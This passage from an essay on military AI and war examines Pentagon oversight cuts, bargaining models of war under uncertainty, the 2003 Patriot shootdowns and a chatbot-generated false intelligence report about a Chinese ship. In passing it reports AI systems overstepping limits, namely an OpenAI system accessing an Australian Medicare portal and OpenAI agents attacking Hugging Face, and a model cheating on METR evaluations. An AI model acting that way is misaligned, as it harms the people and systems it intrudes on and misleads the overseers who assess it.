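Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets, six principles set out in a 2021 memo.

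Six teams had identified risks, which is partly good news because a team that has found a risk can warn the people who will use the system. The survey figures don't show whether anyone has passed on those warnings, or whether the other four teams had looked for risks and found none or had not yet looked.

The three who did not know about monitoring are a bigger concern. Systems and enemies change after testing, so a state that stops watching a fielded weapon will gradually know less about it. But some of the projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet. GAO's ten selected projects are too few to represent the other 368. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that a majority had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

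The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help these teams, was allowed ten staff but had three in February 2026. Pentagon officials say its job is to build trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. It had one person for every 126 reported uses, although the military services and defence agencies do most of the work themselves. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The shortage goes beyond this office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce.

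A working council where the services and agencies could compare problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of these organizations told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's Responsible AI plan were still incomplete.

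Until August 2025 the Pentagon's chief AI officer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and now reports to an under secretary. A defence official said in MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* that the move would not add review layers. That may be true of approvals, but bad news now has to pass through one more office before it reaches the Secretary.

The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to address the staff shortage and to give the council a charter. It had carried out neither by October 22, but the report had been published only eight days earlier.

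### Fewer people to check the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen the armed services' realistic trials of new weapons for more than forty years. Its staff, who are not trying to buy the weapons, give their assessments to Congress and the Secretary of Defense.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. He argued in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that some of the office's functions were redundant or not required by law and slowed the fielding of weapons. The office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The order left 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's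 *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the 82 in the earlier count, so the two counts probably cover different groups. A letter from Sen. Warren's office (2026) cites a USNI News report that the office's budget would fall by 80 percent.

GAO studied the effects a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025. Its action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this made it more likely that troops would get weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning weaknesses that nobody has recorded and that a commander would be the first to find.

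The office's access to existing test data was also disrupted for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages that data. The office lost some of its secure workspace too, which made it harder for officers to work on classified programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs a data store of its own.

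Hegseth's supporters can point out that the services still run their own trials and that GAO found some processes had become simpler. Former senior officials interviewed for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought the cuts could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing an independent check. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintains that the office continued to provide timely, rigorous and independent evaluations. The evidence of harm is mostly testimony from overworked staff about a risk, and no public case yet links a particular weapon's failure to the cuts. GAO also examined weapons in general, not AI weapons.

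Congress gave the office 60 days from the 2026 appropriations act to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing. By May 2026 the office had not done so, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

### What governments can see of private models

Governments do not build most frontier models, so they start out knowing less about them than they would about a weapon from their own laboratory. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports on a workshop about measures, such as crisis hotlines, that might lower suspicion between states. It notes that most developers are outside government and that a model's capabilities are not obvious even after training, because further testing often reveals new ones. Policymakers may therefore be unaware of capabilities within their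 own borders.

Access has improved since then, at least for a few governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and without its cyber filters. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose frontier models may run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that the Pentagon did not add evaluators, equipment or lawyers to match. They also point out that NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, assigns no office or money to the assurance it requires.

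Permission to use a model gives a state only limited access to it. An officer who asks it for a supply plan every day will learn how well it plans supplies, but very little about whether it could break into a network. To find that out, a government needs its own testers, a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and plenty of computing time. To understand how a behaviour arose, the government may also need training records, which METR's investigators saw only because OpenAI let them.

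Most governments have to wait for a company to tell them what its AI systems have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government in September. Better disclosure rules could have shortened the delay between discovery and notification, but not the earlier delay, when OpenAI itself did not know what its system had done.

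At least two months, and possibly almost four, passed between the access and the notice. The same delay would matter to a state that owned an AI weapon, although the portal was not a weapon and Australia did not own the system. A military that installed a new model every 30 days would have replaced the model responsible at least twice before its leaders heard about the problem.

### Whether this is only bureaucracy

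A sceptic could accept all of this and reply that it has little to do with AI, because contractors kept secrets and officials softened bad news long before neural networks existed. On this view, a state that doesn't know what its AI weapons can do needs more staff, better contracts and more direct reporting to the minister.

The sceptic is right about most of this evidence. An empty post in the Responsible AI Division is an ordinary vacancy, and a test office can lose its data whether the weapon is a drone or a tank. In these cases somebody has the knowledge or could easily get it. An investigator with the right clearances and enough time could find the report on fog in the developer's files.

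The developer may also be unsure what its model can do. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, acknowledges that models that can spend longer reasoning are harder to assess. If a state gives a model ten times as much computing power as the developer ever tried, an investigator cannot learn from the developer's files what will happen. The state would have to run new tests, and might then know more about the model than the developer does.

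Weapon makers have been ignorant of their own weapons before. Nobody at the Bureau of Ordnance knew that the Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep, and the Bureau was confident that it didn't. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" a critical cyber capability in Astra was more useful, because governments then knew where to look. With a general model, more such questions are open at once than with earlier weapons, and a new version or a larger computing budget reopens them sooner.

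Uncertainty is also hard for officials to convey to ministers. An official who wanted to give the minister a single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would have to pick one of METR's widely differing estimates, perhaps without realising that it depended on how METR had scored cheating. Pruet and colleagues' interviews with senior national security figures suggest that many leaders would not know enough to ask about this. Several interviewees said that civilian and military leaders' understanding of AI was uneven, and retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan said decision-makers were torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues recommend closer work with technology companies, which is also in OpenAI's interest, but a government that relied on the companies alone would miss whatever the companies had missed.

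With more disclosure, the state would learn what a developer knows but has not passed on. Where the developer doesn't know, the state needs people who can design and run tests and explain the results, including the margin of error, to a minister. The Pentagon has been cutting or failing to hire people for that kind of work since 2025, which makes it harder to find out what developers themselves don't know.

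## Uncertain strength and the decision to fight

The argument's fourth step is that war becomes more likely when leaders know little about the weapons they would fight with. Governments that overrated their weapons have started wars and lost them, which seems to support this step. The standard theory of why states fight supports it only in part. In that theory, two rivals don't fight merely because both are unsure who would win. They may fight if they disagree about who would win, and a state can create such a disagreement by learning more about its own weapons.

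### Why there is usually a deal to be had

War costs both sides lives and money, so they would both be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division the war would have produced. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, therefore argues that an explanation of war has to show what stopped the two sides from finding a deal they both preferred, not just why a leader might expect to gain from fighting.

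Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a strip of land that they can divide at any point. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, measured as shares of the prize. On average, then, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers a deal if its share x is more than p − c_A. B, which keeps 1 − x, prefers a deal if x is less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer any deal in which

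p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is the total cost of the war, c_A + c_B. If war costs each side 0.1 and A has a 60 percent chance of winning, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting.

The result requires a prize that the two sides can divide and leaders who do not seek risk for its own sake. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold, with Hitler as a possible exception to the second. He finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, or one side may have private information, meaning it knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. A can't convince B that it is strong just by saying so, because a weak A would gain by making the same claim, and B knows this.

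Private information about strength can cause war in this way only if leaders know their own military capabilities better than their rivals do. The 2021 claim about AI weapons casts doubt on that assumption.

### When neither side knows

Suppose A has a new drone swarm that nobody has used in war. If it works, A has a 90 percent chance of winning, and if B's jammers defeat it, A has a 30 percent chance. Both governments think the two cases equally likely. A's overall chance of winning is then

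0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

The bargaining range still runs from 0.5 to 0.7, as it would if everyone knew that A's chance was 60 percent. In a war that one side wins outright, doubt about the swarm does not add to the risk, since A's leaders face a 60 percent chance of victory either way. Only the average estimate matters, so the same deals would be available if A and B were much less sure and thought A's chance was equally likely to be 100 or 20 percent.

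Uncertainty about strength can also favour peace, because some leaders dislike unknown odds more than known ones. If each side plans for its own worst case, A counts on only a 30 percent chance of winning and accepts any share of the prize above 0.2. B fears that A has a 90 percent chance and would rather give up almost the whole prize than fight. The bargaining range becomes four times as wide.

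The cost of war may also be uncertain. If there is a 10 percent chance that the swarm will malfunction and raise A's cost from 0.1 to 0.6, A's average cost rises to 0.15 and it will settle for slightly less. But AI weapons could lower the cost of war by replacing soldiers. If the cost to each side fell to 0.02, the bargaining range would be only 0.04 wide, and a small disagreement about strength could eliminate it.

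If neither side knows how well an AI weapon works, that ignorance can still make a war that starts for another reason go badly. A government that believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning may find out within a week that its drone swarm does not work. But this uncertainty did not prevent the government from making a deal before the war.

### How the estimates come apart

Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 75 percent, while B puts A's chance at 50 percent. A wants at least 0.65 of the prize and B offers at most 0.6, so no deal is acceptable to both. In general, the range disappears when the gap between the two estimates is at least as large as the total cost of war. Here the gap is 0.25 and the cost is 0.2. With estimates of 68 and 52 percent, they could still agree on a share for A between 0.58 and 0.62.

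Overconfidence can open such a gap. Fearon quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Blainey attributed this disagreement largely to moods and the evasion of reality. In this example, the range disappears if each government overrates its own chances by just over ten percentage points. New technology may encourage such errors. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. Such a belief could reach a minister through officials who pass on overly favourable ratings, as happened with federal computer projects.

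Two governments may also honestly draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Fearon mentions this possibility for new technologies and tactics but does not consider such disagreement fully rational, reasoning that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimates. That standard is hard to meet for AI systems. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating, and two defence ministries could reasonably choose different scoring rules.

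Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue similarly in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They conclude that rivals will probably disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, and that both might go to war expecting to win. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. AI could plausibly cause rivals to disagree about their relative strength in these ways, but there is not yet evidence from any war that it has.

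The third way is that each side has evidence the other lacks. A may have seen its interceptors hit 90 of 100 targets, while B knows it has fitted heaters to its decoys. Each then has good reason to be confident, and neither can reveal its evidence without helping the other.

### What a rival's confidence reveals

A careful leader might notice that the rival is also ready to fight and wonder why. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) argues that two rational states that reason this way should not fight just because both are optimistic. It illustrates this with a dice game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to bet, the player with the higher roll wins 1, the other loses 1, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

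Alice might think a 4 is good enough to bet on, since it beats three of Bob's possible rolls and loses to two. But Bob would reason the same way and bet only with a 4 or better, so if he bets, her 4 can at best tie. She should therefore bet only with a 5 or a 6. Bob will work this out too, which makes a 5 a bad bet. That leaves only a 6, but if both players bet with a 6, they tie and each pay the fee, so nobody bets.

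Applied to weapons, the argument means that a rival's willingness to fight is evidence about a state's own strength. If B refuses to back down despite A's interceptors, A should consider that B may know something about its own decoys that would lower A's hit rate. A could not have learned this on its own test range.

In 2011, Slantchev and Tarar replied in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that Fey and Ramsay's proof depends on the unrealistic rule that war happens only if both sides stand firm. Under that rule, either side can impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. Unlike Alice, who can refuse a bet, a country can prevent an invasion only by making a good enough offer.

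Slantchev and Tarar use the usual model instead, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose A knows whether its chance of winning is 75 or 45 percent, and B thinks the two equally likely. War still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

| B's offer to A | If A is strong | If A is weak | Average value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | A accepts, B keeps 0.35 | A accepts, B keeps 0.35 | 0.35 |
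| 0.35 | A fights, worth 0.15 to B | A accepts, B keeps 0.65 | 0.40 |

B does better on average with the low offer, although it leads to war half the time. It will take this gamble whenever it thinks the probability that A is strong is below

k = (0.75 − 0.45) / (0.75 − 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6

Slantchev and Tarar call B optimistic when it is below this threshold, and A optimistic when A is in fact strong. By these definitions, war occurs in their model if and only if both sides are optimistic.

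Their objection seems right for most crises, because an attacker doesn't need its victim's consent. Fey and Ramsay accept that war can occur in models where one side can start it, but deny that mutual optimism explains such wars. The dispute is partly about what "optimism" should mean. Fey and Ramsay's advice to doubt one's own strength when a rival stands firm is still sound, and especially useful to the owner of a weapon whose performance depends on what the enemy has prepared.

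In this example, though, A knows how strong it is. If A knew as little about its strength as B does, it would estimate its chance of winning at the average, 60 percent, and accept an offer of 0.5. B would make that offer and keep 0.5, which is more than it gets on average from either offer in the table. Here A's knowledge of its own strength raises the risk of war from zero to one half.

### Testing in secret

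If knowing its own strength can lead A to war, testing its own weapons might too. *Learning When to Fight*, a working paper (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa 2026), studies this possibility with a model in which neither side knows A's strength at first. A can spend resources to find out, for example through a weapons test or a military exercise. B then makes a single offer without knowing whether A has tested or what it found.

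Suppose that A's true chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent, and that war costs each side 0.1. The paper's formulas then give these results, with the cost of testing as a share of the prize.

| Cost of a secret test | How often A tests | B's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | never | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.035 | 87% of the time | 0.505 | 42% |
| 0.01 | always | 0.55 | 33% |

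If tests are expensive, both sides stay ignorant and settle. If tests are cheap, B assumes that A has tested and makes a more generous offer, but A fights if it has found its chance of winning is above 65 percent. The risk of war is highest when tests are moderately expensive, even though A tests less often than when they are cheap. B then offers less because it cannot be sure that A has tested, and a strong A is more likely to reject the lower offer.

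A is tempted to test because B bargains hard. B's offer of 0.50 is just enough for A to accept when A does not know its own strength, so any new information could change A's decision. A larger offer would make the test less useful to A, but B would have to give up more.

Testing can also prevent war when A's strength is very uncertain compared with the cost of fighting. With these costs, A's possible strength must span more than 40 percentage points, which is plausible for a weapon that might fail completely. B then makes a lower offer to an A that it believes has tested. If A has not tested, it rejects that offer and fights, whereas a test might have shown it that it was weak enough to accept. In the model, though, there is no war at all when testing is too expensive. And when the uncertainty is about who would win, rather than one side's private costs, more uncertainty never makes war less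 likely.

The problem arises because the test results are secret. If B saw them too, both states would know p and could find a deal in the range around it. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev's finding that uncertainty about fifteenth-century cannon fuelled conflict at first, and that battlefield demonstrations later reduced conflict by bringing states' beliefs together. They also suggest that a state could announce that it has tested while keeping the results secret. B would then at least know that its opponent knew p.

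The model shows that a state can make war more likely by reducing uncertainty about its own capabilities if its rival remains uncertain about them. But it assumes that B makes one offer, only A can learn, and neither side can show evidence. It also omits other reasons to test, such as finding out whether the interceptors will attack friendly aircraft, so it is not an argument for leaving weapons untested.

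### When self-knowledge helps

*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It models a confrontation in which each side decides how far to escalate before giving way. If escalation reaches a random threshold before either side gives way, disaster follows and both get nothing. A side that gives way gets a safe payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 plus whatever prevailing is worth to it.

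Each side has only a private estimate of what prevailing would be worth. Sorokin and Winter prove that when two evenly matched sides both make more accurate estimates, with no change in the average, peace becomes more likely. If prevailing could be worth anything from 0 to 10 and neither side knows more than that, the chance of avoiding disaster is 28.6 percent. It rises to 53.3 percent if each side knows its own value exactly. With values from 0 to 1, the chance rises from 80 to 87.3 percent.

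Better information pushes the two sides' estimates apart. A side that learns it has little to gain gives way sooner, and one that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The confrontation ends as soon as either gives way, and the proof shows that the earlier concessions outweigh the extra persistence. If only one of two evenly matched sides learns a little more, the chance of peace still rises, by half as much as when both do. If the sides already differ in what they know, better information on one side can make disaster more likely.

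These results concern what each side stands to gain, not its strength. In the model, A's stakes are independent of B's, whereas any increase in A's chance of winning lowers B's by the same amount. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about such cases. Part of their reasoning may still apply, since a state that finds its weapon does not work has a reason to back down early. But a state that finds its weapon works will hold out longer against a rival that doesn't know it is losing. The working paper on secret tests is a better guide to that situation because it models strength directly.

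Their result applies more naturally to what a war would be worth to a state after costs. A government that knew how many of its own soldiers an AI weapon would save might therefore judge better when to concede, even if it learned nothing about who would win.

### Strength that changes after the deal

The models so far keep A's true strength fixed, but AI weapons can change after testing. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, Taylor (2024) examines a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources. After the offer, a random shock makes the rebels stronger or weaker. Both sides see the result, and then either may accept the split or fight. Neither side knows anything the other doesn't, so the model describes changing strength rather than an owner's ignorance of its own weapons.

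Suppose that the two sides start out equal and that war destroys a fifth of the prize. If a side's chance of winning rises to 62.5 percent, it can expect 0.8 × 0.625, or half of the prize, from war, so it needs at least half to keep the peace. If a shock could raise either side's chance above 62.5 percent, each side needs more than half, and no split can guarantee peace. Taylor proves that there is a critical level of uncertainty above which no split can guarantee peace, unless war destroys more than half of the prize.

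Even below the critical level, the government may choose to risk war. When uncertainty is low, it offers the rebels enough to prevent war however strong they turn out to be, and it offers more as uncertainty grows. Eventually this would mean giving up too much, so the government keeps more for itself and hopes that the rebels will turn out to be weak. Beyond that point, more uncertainty makes war more likely and reduces the two sides' total welfare.

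This comes closer to the "dynamic" half of the 2021 claim. A new model or a new enemy decoy could shift the balance between two states soon after they had agreed on a border. But Taylor's two sides can renegotiate after the shock only by fighting, which fits a civil war better than a dispute between governments with diplomatic channels. If A and B could bargain again, there would be a new bargaining range around A's new chance of winning.

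Renegotiation helps less if one side expects the military balance to keep shifting against it. That side may prefer to fight now, because its rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its advantage later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and a rapid series of AI upgrades could make it worse even if both sides knew their strength exactly.

### Threatening with an unproven weapon

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by threatening to harm it if it does. It depends on what the rival believes, so a weapon can deter even if its owner doubts that it works. Suppose B would gain 10 from seizing an island, and A threatens to respond with a weapon that would do 100 in damage to B. If B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A will use the weapon and it will work, B's expected loss is 30, and it stays away. If the weapon would do only 20 in damage, the expected loss is 6, and the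 threat fails. Very destructive weapons can therefore deter despite a lot of doubt, while more limited ones need a good record.

A would normally build such a record by showing the weapon. A test launch proves that a nuclear missile works and does little to help the rival stop it. But showing a cyber weapon may make it useless, so a state must often choose between keeping it secret for use in war and revealing it to make a threat. Most AI-operated weapons fall between these two cases. An air show proves that a drone swarm can fly in formation, but it may give foreign engineers the recordings they need to design a decoy.

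General models may make cyber threats somewhat easier to believe, because their owner can prove a broad ability without naming a particular flaw to exploit. AISI's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview are an example of such proof, although they don't show how the model would do against strong defences. A threat based on such a model would have to be vague about what it could hit, and a rival could easily underrate or overrate the threat.

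### Caution or more weapons

A state that doubts its own weapons may avoid fighting or buy more of them. If a planner needs 90 hits and the interceptors might hit anywhere from 45 to 90 percent of their targets, 200 interceptors would be enough in the worst case. The rival's planner also prepares for the worst and assumes that the same 200 interceptors will hit 180 targets. The extra weapons that each side buys to cover its own doubts therefore look like a threat to the other.

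Horowitz gives reasons to expect caution. Militaries want systems that work and that they can control, and the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its use in critical American systems. He also expects a "trust gap" after the hype, in which a technology works better than people believe. But Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days shows that political leaders can override this caution, and during a hype period they may feel no doubt.

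In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that no state can be confident of winning. A state does not know which research approach will succeed, what its rivals have developed or stolen, or whether a technical lead will survive enemy countermeasures. It may not even know how secure it is. Chinese hackers in the operation known as Volt Typhoon, for example, had access to critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023. Because of this uncertainty, and because war would be even riskier, Drexler recommends cooperation on verification and defensive weapons, which states can begin without giving up their current positions.

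He also thinks removing the uncertainty could be dangerous. A state that became sure it was losing might see this as a threat to its existence and do something extreme, such as setting off a nuclear weapon at high altitude to destroy the other side's data centres. If so, some doubt about who is ahead helps keep the peace.

Drexler makes a stronger case against confidently pursuing dominance than for expecting peace. In Fearon's model, uncertainty makes leaders more willing to settle only if they dislike gambling on unknown odds, and it makes settlement harder if they interpret the same unclear evidence differently. Drexler warns that governments will interpret it differently, so the uncertainty he wants to use to restrain them could also lead both sides to expect victory.

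For nuclear powers, the most important doubt may concern their existing second-strike forces. These are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. If AI helped a rival find them all, the owner could no longer count on retaliating. Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) emphasises that AI can also help the side hiding its weapons, by improving deception.

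Horowitz adds that an attacker would have to track many launchers at once and hit them before they moved. Limited power and poor communications make it hard for underwater drones to follow a submarine continuously. He argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, such as fully automating its warning of nuclear attack, which could start a war that no leader intended. He acknowledges that this prediction is theoretical, because militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems.

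If Horowitz is right, a government that trusts its submarines can tolerate much uncertainty about its drone swarm, because it could still retaliate if the swarm failed. That trust may be justified. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon has recently argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an AI far more intelligent than people. But they point out that a state that wrongly feared its missiles could be destroyed might still be quick to fire them in a crisis.

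## Uncertain behaviour and unintended escalation

A weapon can also bring about a war that no leader chose, even when both governments agree on who would win it. This second route from ignorance to war depends more on how a weapon tends to behave than on how strong it is. According to Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks to Civilians in Armed Conflict*, the US National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, listed several causes of such unintended escalation in 2021: system failures, unknown interactions between systems in combat, difficulties in how people and machines interact, and a pace of fighting that leaves less time to de-escalate.

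### From a malfunction to a war

Suppose the hypothetical interceptors guard state A's coast during a dispute with state B. One night, an interceptor's seeker mistakes a crewed patrol aircraft from B for an attack drone, and the interceptor destroys the aircraft. Nobody in A ordered or wanted this.

B's officers can see where the interceptor came from but not why it attacked. Whether they think A intended the attack depends on what they expected beforehand, as these made-up numbers show.

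| | In a calm month | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deliberate attack that day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Chance of a malfunction that day | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability that this attack was deliberate | 9% | 98% |

The last row is the chance of a deliberate attack divided by the chance of either event. B would probably attribute the loss to an accident in a calm month, but in a crisis it would mistake the same malfunction for the start of a war.

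A's leaders may know little more than B's about the cause of the attack. The interceptor could have had a fault, someone could have hacked it, or a local commander could have changed its permitted targets. The interceptor destroyed itself in the attack, and the surviving log records only that the seeker identified a drone. A can compare the model's digital fingerprint with that of the tested version, which would reveal an altered file within minutes, but finding out whether someone had fed the seeker false signals would take longer. OpenAI had all its own records, but did not discover until July 20 that its agents had carried out the July 11 to 13 attack on Hugging Face.

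Neither government can wait that long. B may bomb A's launchers to protect its other aircraft near the coast. If A's radar then shows bombers approaching, A's commanders must decide whether to fire, possibly before they learn that their own weapon started the fighting. By then leaders are choosing to fight in response to an act that nobody intended.

A person, a delay or a phone call can stop this sequence of events. An officer who has to approve each shot can prevent the first attack, provided the officer has information the seeker doesn't, such as a list of scheduled flights, and time to check it. After the attack, B can pull its aircraft back from the coast instead of bombing the launchers. Waiting carries little risk for B if its forces would survive another attack, but great risk if they might not.

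A can also call B to explain, but a government that had attacked on purpose would claim a malfunction too. A will be more convincing if it does something an attacker would avoid, such as shutting down every interceptor on that coast and letting B fly a drone past to check. The shutdown leaves A exposed, which gives B reason to believe the explanation.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery combines missiles, a radar, and a computer that classifies what the radar detects. The batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

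On the night of March 22, two British Tornado aircraft were returning to an air base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a Patriot missile destroyed the second aircraft and killed its pilot and navigator. The Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry found that the battery followed its self-defence rules but misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

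A ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, lists some of the contributing factors. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed. The Patriot's computer also used very wide criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The Board explained that these criteria were based on many different missiles available worldwide, according to a copy of its explanation in the aviation forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*. The Tornado happened to match the criteria as it began its descent. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat.

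The crew had about a minute to decide. The Board found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if this crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew also had little chance to ask anyone else. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was operating on its own because vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf.

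Two days later, an F-16's instruments warned its American pilot that a radar had targeted the aircraft. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, the pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, but the pilot had fired before knowing whose radar it was, as B's pilots might in the invented example. Another Patriot battery later shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

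The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents. It found that the identification equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone", and that the Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks, but this war involved nine missile engagements amid some 41,000 friendly sorties. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

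The Patriot's error rate looks much worse per engagement than per friendly sortie. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles, at least eight of them successfully, and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements (18 percent) were errors. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable. The rate per friendly sortie was about 1 in 20,000. By the formula for clean trials, a tester would need about 61,000 friendly sorties without an error to rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence, more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign.

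Engineers had programmed the Patriot's classification criteria, so investigators could find the faulty ones and say how to correct them. If a trained seeker made a similar error, investigators would have only a list of parameters and would need experiments to find the cause, so the owner might wait longer for an explanation. Human control of the Patriot was a limited safeguard, because a crew with one minute and no other information could do little except accept the computer's classification.

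The shootdown of the Tornado did not lead to fighting between Britain and the United States, because Britain had no reason to think its ally had attacked on purpose. If the aircraft had belonged to a hostile neighbour of Iraq, that government would have had to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report claimed that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The claim was false and came from a chatbot. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) credits the story to CNN, which broke it on September 18, citing four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not comment, so the public account depends on those sources.

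The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, who had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the analyst did not notice the error and used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report.

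Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials examined the report more closely, realised that AI had produced its contents and stopped the operation. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which material the chatbot misidentified, or what checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding.

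The formatting may have mattered as much as the original error, because the text looked like any other analyst's report. A commander would probably have asked for the evidence behind it if it had looked like a chatbot's answer.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is probably too strong. According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. There is a precedent from 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. But that inspection took place by agreement, and an armed boarding during a regional war would have been riskier.

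The case only partly fits the path from malfunction to war, because American commanders would have ordered the boarding deliberately, based on false information. But China would have seen only armed Americans seizing its ship, and Washington would have had to work out that its own report was wrong before it could explain. Officials had time to check because a cargo ship moves slowly, whereas the Patriot crew had a minute. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. Without such guidelines, catching the next error may depend on whether somebody happens to check.

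### Language models in simulated crises

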